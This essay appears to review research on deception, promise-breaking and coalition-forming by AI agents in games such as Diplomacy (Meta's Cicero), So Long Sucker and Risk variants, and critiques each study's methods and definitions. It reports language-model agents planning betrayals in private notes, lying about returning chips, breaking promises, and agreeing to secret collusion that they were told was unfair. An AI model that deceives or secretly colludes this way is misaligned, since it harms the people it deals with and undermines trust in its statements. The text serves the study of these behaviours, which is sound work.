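Even if every plan were sincere, the premeditation rate would not establish deception, because it compares actions with announcements and doesn't account for whether the agent expected to be believed. A plan to break an announcement is a plan to deceive only if the agent hopes to create a false belief. By the middle of the diners' game, GPT agents had seen each other break almost every announcement and gave each other trust scores close to 1. An agent that then says "cheap" and orders an expensive meal has little reason to think it is fooling anyone, so its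 announcement is much like the company's opening bluff. The evidence for deception is much stronger in the first round, when no agent had a record yet and GPT agents still broke 90% of their announcements.

In the one-shot study, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade the explanations that models gave for 20,428 broken announcements, on a five-point scale of awareness. In 54% of the explanations, the model either didn't mention its announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the departure. The researchers conclude that most promise-breaking is unreflective and that this holds for most models, but such explanations were in the majority for only four of the nine models. Their share ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano.

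A model's failure to mention its promise is also poor evidence that it was unaware of it. The model had just read its announcement in the prompt and had to give only brief reasoning. A person explaining in one sentence why they took five fish might not mention a promise that someone else wrote for them. Intent can't be ruled out because a confession is missing, any more than it can be proved by a written plan.

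Interventions would be more convincing than either. Researchers could hide the plan before the final choice, or change "expensive" to "cheap" in it, and see whether the agent's order changes. They could also tell an agent that nobody will hear its announcement. If it still plans to announce one thing and do another, it probably isn't trying to change anyone's beliefs.

An agent's private plans can help predict broken announcements, whether or not those plans amount to intentions. Suppose the company that runs the agent reads its plans and raises an alarm whenever an announcement differs from the plan. Across the 18 same-model conditions, about 90% of those alarms would have preceded a broken announcement, and they would have covered about 79% of all the breaks. The other parties in a negotiation can't use this warning, because they see only the announcement.

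## Was Cicero honest? A disputed case

Researchers disagree about whether Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Meta presented in 2022, deceived the people it played against. Its makers called it largely honest, while its critics called it an expert liar. Cicero is now a historical system, and its small language model could do little except talk about Diplomacy. It is still a good test of the definitions because separate software chose its moves and the language model then wrote messages to fit them, so one can ask whether a message matched the plan behind it.

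### How Cicero worked

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that Cicero repeated the same cycle throughout each round of talks. Suppose it is playing Austria and is about to write to Turkey.

1. It predicts every other player's orders from the board and its conversations. The prediction starts from how people tend to play and then shifts towards orders that would benefit the player concerned, so a promise that Turkey would be foolish to keep counts for less.
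2. It plans its own orders, choosing those that do best against the predicted ones.
3. From the orders that Turkey might plausibly give, it picks the ones that would help Austria most.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders. If Austria plans to support a Turkish move to Rumania, the message might offer that support.
5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would weaken Austria's position.
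6. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it submits its latest plan.

Its earlier messages had only a slight hold on the plan. Cicero chose the orders $a$ with the highest value of

$$u(a) + 0.003 \ln \tau(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is its expected share of the final score and $\tau(a)$ is the estimated probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation. Suppose people who had promised Turkey support would give it 100 times as often as they would attack. Attacking then costs Cicero 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. It would still attack if that raised its expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points, in a game where the average player scores 14.3%. The estimate $u$ came from the board and recent orders, not from messages, so it took no direct account of the trust that a broken promise would cost later.

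The researchers trained the language model on about 12.9 million messages from human games, many of them lies. If they had paired each message with the orders its sender finally gave, the model would have learned to say one thing while planning another. Instead, they had a second model infer which orders each message implied. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report in the supplement to the same paper that they removed the most deceitful-looking 5% of turns from that second model's training data. They scored a turn as deceitful if the recipient seemed likely to write something like "you lied to me last turn" afterwards.

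These measures worked well but not perfectly. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan. The contradiction filter caught 65% of contradictory messages, but its test set contained only 20 of them.

Another filter matters more to the dispute. In sensitive situations, Cicero drafted eight messages and estimated how a recipient who didn't know its plan would respond to each. It then discarded the three whose expected responses were worst for its planned orders. For example, if Cicero was playing Austria and planned to take Bulgaria, a message that would prompt Turkey to guard Bulgaria would score badly. Brown and colleagues call this "discretion" and compare it to not announcing your move in rock-paper-scissors.

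*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as a system that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. That description is hard to reconcile with this filter, which the researchers built to prevent leaks and which explicitly predicted the opponent's response.

### The league and the claims about honesty

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The website had a general notice that it took part in AI research, but nobody told these players that one of their opponents was a program.

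Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further, tweeting that Cicero's design meant it would "never intentionally backstab", because its messages matched what it planned at the time, though it sometimes changed its plans.

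Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it didn't lie. He said it volunteered information only for a purpose but usually answered direct questions honestly. The published simulations don't show that honesty helped. Against six programs that imitated human players, Cicero scored 32.0%, while a version whose messages were neither linked to its plans nor filtered scored 35.5%. This is weak evidence either way, because the imitators were easy to exploit by sending them more messages.

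### The promise to England

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the league transcripts and concluded that Cicero lied, broke deals and planned deceptions. In their main example, Cicero played France. It talked with Germany about attacking the North Sea, then promised England support if anyone attacked there. Afterwards it told Germany to go ahead and mentioned that England thought it had French support.

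Their argument has three premises:

- Cicero promised to support England.
- When it made the promise, it was already planning to help Germany.
- England believed the promise, and this served Cicero by leaving England exposed.

The dispute is mainly about what Cicero was planning. Because it replanned after every message, it could have been planning to help Germany, switched to defending England, written an honest promise, and then switched back. Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the promise because the agreement with Germany came first. But that order only means Cicero would have had to change its plan twice. A LessWrong essay, *We need to talk about Cicero*, accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception.

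Cicero's message to England could also have been based on a slightly outdated plan. According to the supplement, the researchers ran a separate machine for each conversation to save time, and new messages from Germany did not interrupt the machine that was writing to England. This would explain a contradiction between messages written seconds apart, but not one that lasted for much of a turn. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know which orders Cicero was planning when it wrote to England, and the messages alone don't show that.

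Even if the promise was honest, Cicero didn't correct England after changing its plan, and its message to Germany referred to England's mistaken belief. That would count as deception if a person did it. But the remark to Germany is weaker evidence of intent than it would be from a person, since a model trained on human messages might produce such a line only because people often write one in that situation.

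### The attack on Russia

In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

Cicero clearly broke a commitment, and if Russia was relying on the agreement, Cicero also betrayed Russia. Park and colleagues consider this dishonest too, because they hold that honesty requires making a commitment sincerely and then keeping it. *We need to talk about Cicero* objects that the requirement to keep the commitment is too strict. Someone who agrees to share a flat but backs out after getting a dream job in another town has not been dishonest, provided they promptly tell the other person. Cicero gave no such warnings, which counts against it.

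Asking whether the agreement was sincere is also problematic, because Cicero's planner chose orders only for the current turn. When a message needed to refer to later moves, those moves came from a model that imitated what people would do and looked no further than the next turn of movement. Cicero therefore had no long-term plan that a promise of lasting peace could match or contradict. Russia would have been wrong to rely on the promise whether or not it counted as sincere.

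Cicero's explanation for the attack doesn't help much, because it may have had little to do with why the planner chose to attack. Brown and colleagues list explaining the reasons for Cicero's moves among the language model's common weaknesses.

### The excuse about a phone call

Meta's computers once failed for ten minutes during a game, and another player asked Cicero where it had been. It replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

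Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. Philosophers wouldn't call it bald-faced, because the other player could easily have believed it. The statement was false, but Cicero probably didn't believe it was false. Nothing in the published design suggests that Cicero kept a record of where it had "been", or that its planner had any use for the excuse.

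The excuse looks much more like an imitation of human small talk. Brown and colleagues knew that the model made up details about its personal life and problems with the website because players often discuss such things. They blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "internet", to make this less common.

The excuse did help to sustain a more important false belief, that Cicero was a person. The researchers deliberately let players in the league believe this, partly to find out whether Cicero could pass as human and partly because players might treat a known program differently. They told the players the truth after the experiment. It is much easier to show that the researchers intended to deceive than that Cicero did.

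### Can a program deceive if its plans keep changing?

One reply to all these charges is that deception requires intentions, and a plan that may last only seconds is hardly an intention. *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that deception normally involves a stable, hidden goal, but concludes that the practical test is whether a system's messages and actions look strategically deceptive and leave another player worse off. By that standard, it says, Cicero lied a great deal.

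Park and colleagues avoid the question of intention by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They also argue that AI systems may have beliefs and goals if, as many philosophers hold, a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behavior. Other philosophers require a particular kind of internal representation, which AI systems less clearly have.

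Cicero can more plausibly be said to have intentions than the language-model agents that wrote down their plans in the repeated games. Cicero's plan determined its orders and shaped its messages, while the agents' written plans may not have controlled their actions. Cicero changed its plans often, but it pursued a high score throughout the game. Frequent replanning therefore doesn't rule out deception, though it makes it harder to show that a particular promise was false when Cicero made it.

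Replanning also reveals a weakness in Lewis's defence, because a promise is supposed to tell the listener what the speaker will do, not just what the speaker is planning at that moment. If a person's plans changed every 30 seconds, every message could be sincere, but allies still couldn't rely on that person's promises.

### What 24 later games found

Critics chose the examples from the league because they looked deceptive, so those examples can't show how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of deception from the 24 games in which they also measured persuasion. Their software flagged promised moves that were missing from a player's final orders, and people marked their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies.

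| Sender and recipient | Messages | Software flagged a broken commitment | Sender admitted a lie | Recipient suspected a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | – | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | – |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although the software flagged fewer of Cicero's messages. But their suspicions were a poor guide to honesty. Only five of the 162 messages they suspected from other people were lies that the sender had admitted. Choosing 162 messages at random would have caught about three such lies.

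The lie rates in the table differ from the published ones. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of people's messages were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people, dividing both counts by all 7,395 messages that people sent. This exaggerates the difference, because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. Dividing each count by the number of messages sent to that kind of recipient gives 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as to each other, not six times as the published rates imply.

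USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) says that people lied more to Cicero once they recognized it as an AI. That is plausible, but these counts don't test it because they show who received each message, not whether the sender thought the recipient was an AI.

The comparison of broken commitments is much less reliable than it looks. When experts checked a sample of messages, only 20 of the software's 39 flags were right, a precision of 51%. The software sometimes misread a conditional promise, or took a short reply such as "Sure" as agreement to a move nobody had proposed. The researchers did not report precision separately for people and Cicero. If it were 65% for Cicero and 33% for people, the overall figure would still be about 51%. The apparent difference would then vanish, with corrected rates of 0.49% for Cicero's messages to people, 0.40% for people's messages to Cicero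 and 0.51% for people's messages to each other.

Counting broken commitments per message also favors Cicero because it wrote so many messages. The software flagged 130 broken commitments across 99 Cicero seats, including those in messages to other copies of Cicero, or 1.3 per seat in each game. For people, it flagged 98 across 69 seats, or 1.4 per seat. The software missed broken alliances, and people often lied about alliances, so the true figure for people may be higher.

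People also broke promises that they had marked as true. In four of the games, experts identified 16 deceptive messages among the 1,611 that people sent, but the senders had marked only three of the 16 as lies. One person playing France agreed to stay out of Burgundy, marked the message as true and then moved in. Some of these players may have marked their messages carelessly, but others probably changed their plans later, as Cicero's makers say it did.

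### Which charges hold

The answer depends on the definition, and differs from case to case.

| Case | Broken commitment? | Lie? | Intentional deception? | Deception as Park and colleagues define it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to England | Yes, if France's orders followed its last message to Germany | Only if Cicero was planning to help Germany when it wrote to England | Probably, if Cicero's plans count as intentions, because it left England misled | Yes, if it was part of a pattern |
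| Attack on Russia | Yes | Not shown, as there was no long-term plan for the promise to contradict | Not shown | Not from the attack alone |
| Phone excuse | No | Probably not | By the researchers about its identity, but not clearly by Cicero | Arguably, because their definition covers false statements that a model learned by imitation |

Lewis's claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab is too strong, because its planner could choose to attack an ally who was relying on its word. The weaker claim that it was "largely honest" fits the 24 games reasonably well, if honesty means keeping specific promises about the current turn. The software flagged fewer than one in a hundred of Cicero's messages to people, and about half of all flags were wrong.

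The best evidence that Cicero deceived people systematically is the filter that discarded messages likely to put an opponent on guard. The filter operated in only about 15% of situations, and it removed ordinary blunders as well as leaks. But when Cicero planned an attack, it favored messages that left the victim unprepared, even if every statement in them was true. A measure that only compares promises with orders would miss this kind of deception.

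## Coalitions and betrayal

A coalition is a group that coordinates to gain at the expense of those outside it or to pass a deal. Austria and Turkey form one when they agree to attack Russia together. Betrayal means turning against an ally who is relying on the alliance. Austria betrays Turkey if it takes Bulgaria while Turkey's army is away fighting Russia.

An attack is a betrayal only if the two sides were allies; otherwise it is ordinary hostility. Game theorists use "defect" more broadly, for any player that benefits itself at the others' expense, even if it has promised them nothing. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), language-model agents decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to their group. Without any communication, agents running on Grok gave 1.5 tokens on average and those running on Qwen gave none. Although the Grok agents were selfish, they rarely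 misled others, and the researchers put their rate of deception at only 0.9%. The Qwen agents made 143 explicit promises during the experiments and broke 13.3% of them.

Deception and betrayal can also occur separately. Austria can deceive Russia, its enemy, without betraying it. It can also betray its ally Turkey without having deceived it, if it intended to keep its promises until a better offer arrived a minute before orders were due. If Austria instead announces that it is leaving the alliance while Turkey can still bring its army home, a later attack may break a promise, but it doesn't exploit Turkey's reliance on the alliance.

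*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) looks for warning signs of betrayal in Diplomacy players' messages. It identifies betrayals from the players' moves, counting cases where two players help each other for a time and then one attacks the other. It assumes that the victim was unaware of the danger, since otherwise she would have stopped helping. That rule is practical for sorting many games, but a player may well suspect an ally and keep helping because she has nobody else.

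### Dividing 100 points by majority vote

Some alliances are unstable whatever terms the allies agree on. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo must divide 100 points, and any division with two votes passes. Ana and Ben agree to take 50 each. Cleo would get nothing, so she offers Ben more than 50 before the vote, and the bidding continues.

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben agree | 50 | 50 | 0 |
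| Cleo wins Ben over | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Ana wins Cleo over | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Ben wins Ana over | 55 | 45 | 0 |

Each new proposal gives both of its supporters more than the previous one did. An equal three-way split can be overturned too, because any two players could drop the third and take 50 each.

To see that every division has this weakness, let the three shares be $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$, which add up to 100. Two players who together have less than 100 can take all 100 and both gain. A division is therefore safe only if

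$$x_A + x_B \ge 100, \quad x_A + x_C \ge 100, \quad x_B + x_C \ge 100$$

Adding these gives $2(x_A + x_B + x_C) \ge 300$, so the shares would have to total at least 150. The core is the set of outcomes that no group can overturn to the benefit of all its members, and in this game it is empty.

Ana therefore can't secure Ben's loyalty by being generous, because even if she offers him 90, Cleo can offer 95. Real votes end because there is a deadline or the first proposal to get two votes is final. The winning pair then succeeds through timing or trust, not because its terms were unbeatable.

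*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reviews experiments by Miller, Montero and Vanberg in which human proposers more often excluded the player who would get more if talks failed. In a single-round version, Diermeier and Gailmard found a slight tendency to approach the player who would get least if talks failed. A good BATNA strengthens a party in two-party talks, but under majority rule it can lead proposers to leave that party out because they would have to offer it more.

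### When betrayal pays

Allies who meet repeatedly have a reason to stay loyal that allies in a single vote don't. Suppose Austria gets $R$ each turn while it and Turkey both keep their alliance, and $P$ each turn after it collapses. If Austria attacks while Turkey is still loyal, it gets $T$ for that turn, where $T > R > P$. Suppose also that one betrayal ends the alliance for good.

The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next turn counts compared with this one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there won't be a next turn. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, $\delta$ is at most 0.9.

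Permanent loyalty is worth $R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots$, which adds up to $R/(1-\delta)$. Betrayal is worth $T$ now and $P$ on every later turn. Loyalty is at least as good if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With $T = 5$, $R = 3$ and $P = 1$, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At $\delta = 0.6$, loyalty is worth 7.5 and betrayal 6.5, so Austria should stay loyal. At $\delta = 0.4$, loyalty is worth 5 and betrayal about 5.7.

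Cooperation can last when the formula's condition is met, but it may still fail. If Austria expects Turkey to attack next turn, staying loyal may be a mistake no matter how patient Austria is. The payoffs also change during a real game. Kramár and colleagues built Diplomacy agents that learned when breaking a contract would benefit them.

### What other parties change

In the two-player calculation, the victim of a betrayal is always there to retaliate. With several parties, the victim may be gone, but others may retaliate on its behalf. The table applies the same formula to some variations, with invented payoffs for Austria.

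| Situation | Each turn while loyal | Turn of the betrayal | Each later turn | Lowest $\delta$ for loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey is the only ally and survives | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The attack wins a bigger prize | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Russia pays Austria 2 to attack | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The attack eliminates Turkey half the time | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| The attack always eliminates Turkey | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 |
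| Italy is also an ally and would retaliate | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Italy would retaliate, but Turkey is always eliminated | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Austria betrays Turkey and Italy at once | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 |

If Turkey is eliminated, Austria no longer has to defend that border, so in the table, Austria is assumed to keep getting 3 a turn. When elimination is certain, the threshold reaches 1, and betrayal is always the more profitable choice. Weak allies are easier to eliminate, so they are in more danger of betrayal than strong ones.

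A third party that remembers a betrayal can restore the deterrent. Suppose Italy will end its own alliance with Austria if Austria betrays Turkey. The threshold then falls from 1 to 0.5, even if Turkey is sure to be eliminated. This protection fails if Austria can attack both allies at once, if Italy wanted Turkey gone anyway, or if Italy never learns what Austria had promised.

A known last round weakens loyalty further. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the final round, so a selfish player will betray its ally then. If both players know this, neither has anything to lose by betraying the other in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument requires everyone to be sure that the others are selfish and will reason this way. Otherwise, an alliance can last until close to the end. A Diplomacy player one turn away from winning with 18 centers is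 in the same position as a player in the last round, because it won't need allies afterwards.

### So Long Sucker

Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented a game in 1950 that puts all these pressures on four people at one table. Its rules, as De Carufel and Jerade (2024) explain in *So Long Sucker*, are fairly short. In Nash's version, each player starts with seven chips of one color. A player takes a turn by putting a chip on an existing pile or starting a new one, then choosing who goes next from the players whose colors aren't in that pile. (If all four colors are in it, the rules decide.)

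When two chips of the same color land on top of each other, the player of that color captures the pile, discards at least one chip from it and moves next. Players can use or give away captured chips. A player who has to move but has no chips and can't get one from another player is out. The last player left wins. Players can make deals at any time, but only in front of everyone, and nothing enforces the deals.

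In an example from De Carufel and Jerade, Yellow is short of chips and has the turn, and Red wants to capture a pile that contains a yellow chip. Red proposes that Yellow put a blue chip on an empty space and pass the turn to Red, who will then capture the pile and return the yellow chip. Yellow has to act first, so Red can capture the pile and keep the chip, and Yellow may soon be out of the game and unable to retaliate. But Blue and Green heard the promise and may refuse Red's next offer.

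Hausner, Nash and colleagues (1964) write in *So Long Sucker* that a player has to enter temporary, unenforceable agreements to win, but that this is "usually not sufficient" and at some point it "may be to the advantage of a player to renege". Popular accounts go further and say that winning requires betrayal. Only one player can win, so every alliance has to end, but it can end without a broken promise. Red and Yellow could complete their deal over one pile and owe each other nothing. However, a player who promises to stand by an ally to the end can't keep that promise and win.

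When two players are left in So Long Sucker, neither can form an alliance, and the game becomes a matter of calculation. De Carufel and Jerade work out winning strategies for this stage when only those two players' colors remain. In *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, Sharan (2024) says AI researchers have paid the game little attention and tests whether agents can learn its rules and basic strategy by trial and error.

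### Four language models in 162 games

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* describes an informal trial from January 2026, in which language models played So Long Sucker and exchanged messages. In 146 games, the four players were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. In another 16, all four were copies of Gemini. A follow-up with the same title gives different results for the long games. The table shows the percentage of games each model won.

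| Model | Three chips each, about 17 turns | Seven chips each, first write-up | Seven chips each, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 67 | 10 | 20 |
| Gemini | 9 | 90 | 70 |
| Qwen | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi | 5 | 0 | 10 |

GPT-OSS won most of the short games and Gemini most of the long ones, which lasted about 54 turns. In games with five chips each, they won 40% apiece. The first write-up attributes the reversal to manipulation compounding over a longer game. Gemini repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and promised to return them later, then declared the bank closed.

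A promise to return the chips is a lie if Gemini didn't mean to return them, despite the write-ups' claim that Gemini never technically lied. In another example, Gemini planned in its private notes to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue. It suggested to Yellow that the two of them could both win, which the rules make impossible.

Gemini didn't mention the bank when it played against copies of itself, and it talked constantly about taking fair turns. The write-ups present this as evidence that it cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. They also cite the even win rates of about 25%, but four copies of one model must each win 25% of games on average however they behave. Each of those games presumably still ended with three copies eliminated. The friendly talk may also have spread because the copies imitated one another's messages.

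The reversal itself is also uncertain. Neither write-up explains why the long-game figures changed or gives the number of long games. The percentages are all multiples of 10, which would fit a sample as small as ten. Longer games also require players to track more chips, so Gemini may have won them by playing better rather than by manipulating anyone. Running the same games without messages would help distinguish better play from manipulation. The counts of manipulative phrases don't help with this, because a player may say "as promised" after keeping a promise.

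In the follow-up, members of the public each played against three AI opponents and won 88.4% of 605 completed games. This makes it hard to argue that the models' manipulation would work on people. However, most of the 6,047 sessions were unfinished. The follow-up dismisses the concern that losing players quit, because only 0.7% of the people who left after taking a turn had already been eliminated. But people can see that they are losing well before they are eliminated.

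The follow-up also suggests that people won because the AI players fought each other, choosing AI targets 86% of the time. Random choices would have produced about 67%, since two of each AI player's three opponents were AI players.

### Which promises language models break in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues' study of Diplomacy is more systematic. Besides their persuasion experiments, they tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages and sorted the promises into four kinds. When it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy judged from France's next orders whether France had kept the promise.

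The table shows the percentage of promises that each model broke. The share of its promises that were of that kind is in brackets.

| Model | Defense (such as not attacking) | Neutrality (staying out of a conflict) | Offense (joint attacks) | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34.1 (7.9) | 25.3 (48.8) | 62.3 (25.6) | 74.4 (17.7) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9 (14.7) | 10.4 (41.8) | 59.8 (25.2) | 65.8 (18.3) |
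| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 (13.3) | 29.9 (30.4) | 61.6 (47.9) | 71.8 (8.4) |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 (27.8) | 23.2 (31.9) | 78.1 (5.4) | 76.0 (35.0) |

All four models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another unit or join an attack, but far fewer of their other promises. Duffy and colleagues call every broken promise a betrayal. They suggest that the models had some understanding of the strategic drawbacks of keeping a promise, because they broke the ones that would limit their freedom most.

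A simpler explanation is that many of these "betrayals" may be closer to mistakes in writing orders. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write one particular order correctly. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time before the researchers improved its instructions. The standard instructions also listed the support a model could give its own units, but it had to work out for itself what support it could give other powers. A promise to attack in a later year could also count as broken, because the second judge looked only at the next orders.

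Broken promises of defense and neutrality are better evidence of betrayal, since breaking them usually takes a deliberate move. Kimi-K2 broke about half of its defensive promises and Gemini less than a fifth. Across all types of promises, Kimi-K2 broke 51.2% and Gemini 35.2%. Kimi-K2 promised more joint attacks, but this explains only a small part of the gap. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

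Models broke more promises to immediate neighbors than to other players. Duffy and colleagues point out that neighbors are natural allies early in the game and competitors later. France's neighbors are also the only players it can easily attack. France can easily keep a promise not to invade Turkey when it has no units near Turkey.

In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless Italy pulled back two armies, and offered peace and talks about a demilitarized zone in return. Italy, played by the small model Devstral-Small, complied fully. About a year and a half later, in spring 1908, France invaded Italy with the army it had moved to Tuscany under the agreement. This comes close to betrayal, because Italy had relied on the deal when it weakened its border, although an agreement made under threat is hardly an alliance. Kimi-K2's diary shows that it planned the invasion,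 but doesn't show that it already had this plan when it made the offer.

When Kimi-K2 played Turkey against OpenAI's stronger o3, the roles were reversed. Turkey gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, and Russia, played by o3, moved on to Ankara in the same turn. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weaker models and submits to stronger ones, but two games are too few to establish that, especially since Kimi-K2 played a different country in each.

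Loyalty to allies may also lower a player's score. As France, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 when players couldn't send messages, but only 0.65 more when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's friendly relations made it less likely to take its allies' territory. Only the first gap was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two gaps differ.

These results cover only France, in games that stopped in 1925 and allowed three rounds of talk per turn, mostly against small opponents. The models' instructions stated the final year, so they knew when each game would end. To check the judging, the researchers had GPT-4o label 50 messages at three settings. The labels matched 84% of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. But this compares GPT-4o with itself, so it measures consistency and is only weak evidence of accuracy.

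### Are people or AI agents more loyal?

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and language-model agents play a simplified version of the board game Risk together. Each of the four players has a secret goal of controlling two regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players negotiate in private and can send troops to help each other, but nothing enforces their deals. Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with only AI players.

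People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the mixed pool of AI agents kept 70.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, significantly more than people did. The study's summary calls people "significantly less reliable partners" than AI agents, but only the comparison with Gemini supports this. People were also more likely to attack the players they negotiated with, and they won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the AI pool.

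In a larger set of games, instructing one agent to deceive when necessary raised its win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. The share of its negotiations in which it sent deceptive messages rose from 21% to 83%, but the share of agreements it kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%, so most of the extra deception didn't involve breaking a deal.

Like deception, telling agents to bargain harder or to ask for more military support raised their win rate, to 30.9% in each case. An agent that couldn't negotiate won only 12.3% of its games. Deception had no consequences after a game ended, whereas parties that expect to deal with each other again have more to lose.

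### Do agents form stable coalitions?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested whether six agents could sort themselves into stable teams to answer questions. They call an arrangement Nash-stable if no single agent would prefer to join another team or work alone. Unlike the core, this test does not consider whether a group would leave together. With ordinary prompts, 41.8% of arrangements were Nash-stable. When the prompts led agents through each team's skills, likely performance and coordination costs, the figure rose to 73.2%.

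What these figures measure is unclear. The study's formula calculates a team's value by taking the best member's score for each skill, averaging those scores, and subtracting a coordination penalty of $0.15k^{1.3}$ for $k$ members. The members share that value equally. The weakest of the six agents gets about 0.51 by working alone. Even a pair with perfect scores would get only $(1 - 0.37)/2$, or about 0.32 each, and members of larger teams would get less. The only Nash-stable arrangement should therefore be all six agents working alone.

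The researchers checked stability by asking agents what they preferred, not by calculating their payoffs. The higher figure may therefore mean only that the longer prompt produced more consistent answers. They also assume that agents report their preferences truthfully, but an agent looking for a better alliance has reason to misreport them.

### Secret alliances

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, asked whether agents would join a coalition they knew was unfair. During a four-player game, the researchers offered an agent either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them. They told the agent that the advantage was unfair to the others. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the alliance formed only if its chosen partner also agreed.

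Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. A model's refusal of an openly unfair offer is therefore poor evidence that it would refuse the same offer described neutrally.

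The opposite change, making the offer raise ethical concerns, reduced acceptance among the larger models to between 0% and 16%. The original willingness may also have come partly from the offer's apparent source. When the researchers removed the statement that the offer came from the game's designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, although its acceptance of the hints didn't change.

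To see how the alliances affected play, Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models play Liar's Bar. In this game, players put cards face down and make claims about them, and only the next player may challenge a claim. After two players gained a secret channel, the rate at which they challenged others' claims fell from 97.6% to 30.7%. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their secret messages included a pact not to challenge each other, and about 80% revealed the sender's cards.

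The other two players fell behind without knowing that an alliance existed. They were rivals and had never relied on the pair's loyalty, so the pair colluded against them but did not betray them. When an alliance is public, outsiders can respond to it. In So Long Sucker, for example, a player who hears two others make a deal can try to outbid one of them. The outsiders in Liar's Bar had no reason to try this because the alliance was secret.

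## Detecting deceptive offers

When Austria offers to support Turkey's attack on Rumania, Turkey can look for three kinds of evidence that the offer is false. The wording of Austria's messages may suggest deception, for example if they have suddenly become very warm. Austria may have too much to gain from the offer, because the attack would draw Turkey's army out of a province that Austria could take. Austria may also have a record of breaking its promises.

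### How well people spot lies

People playing Diplomacy have all of this evidence and are still bad at detecting lies. In the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran with Cicero, people suspected 162 messages from other people of being lies, but only five were admitted lies. Their recall was 11% and their precision was 3%, when 2% of all messages between people were lies.

The players may have been somewhat better at detecting deception than these figures suggest. Senders left some deceptive messages unmarked, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Players who no longer believed an ally at all might also not have bothered to flag every message.

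### Why rare lies make false alarms costly

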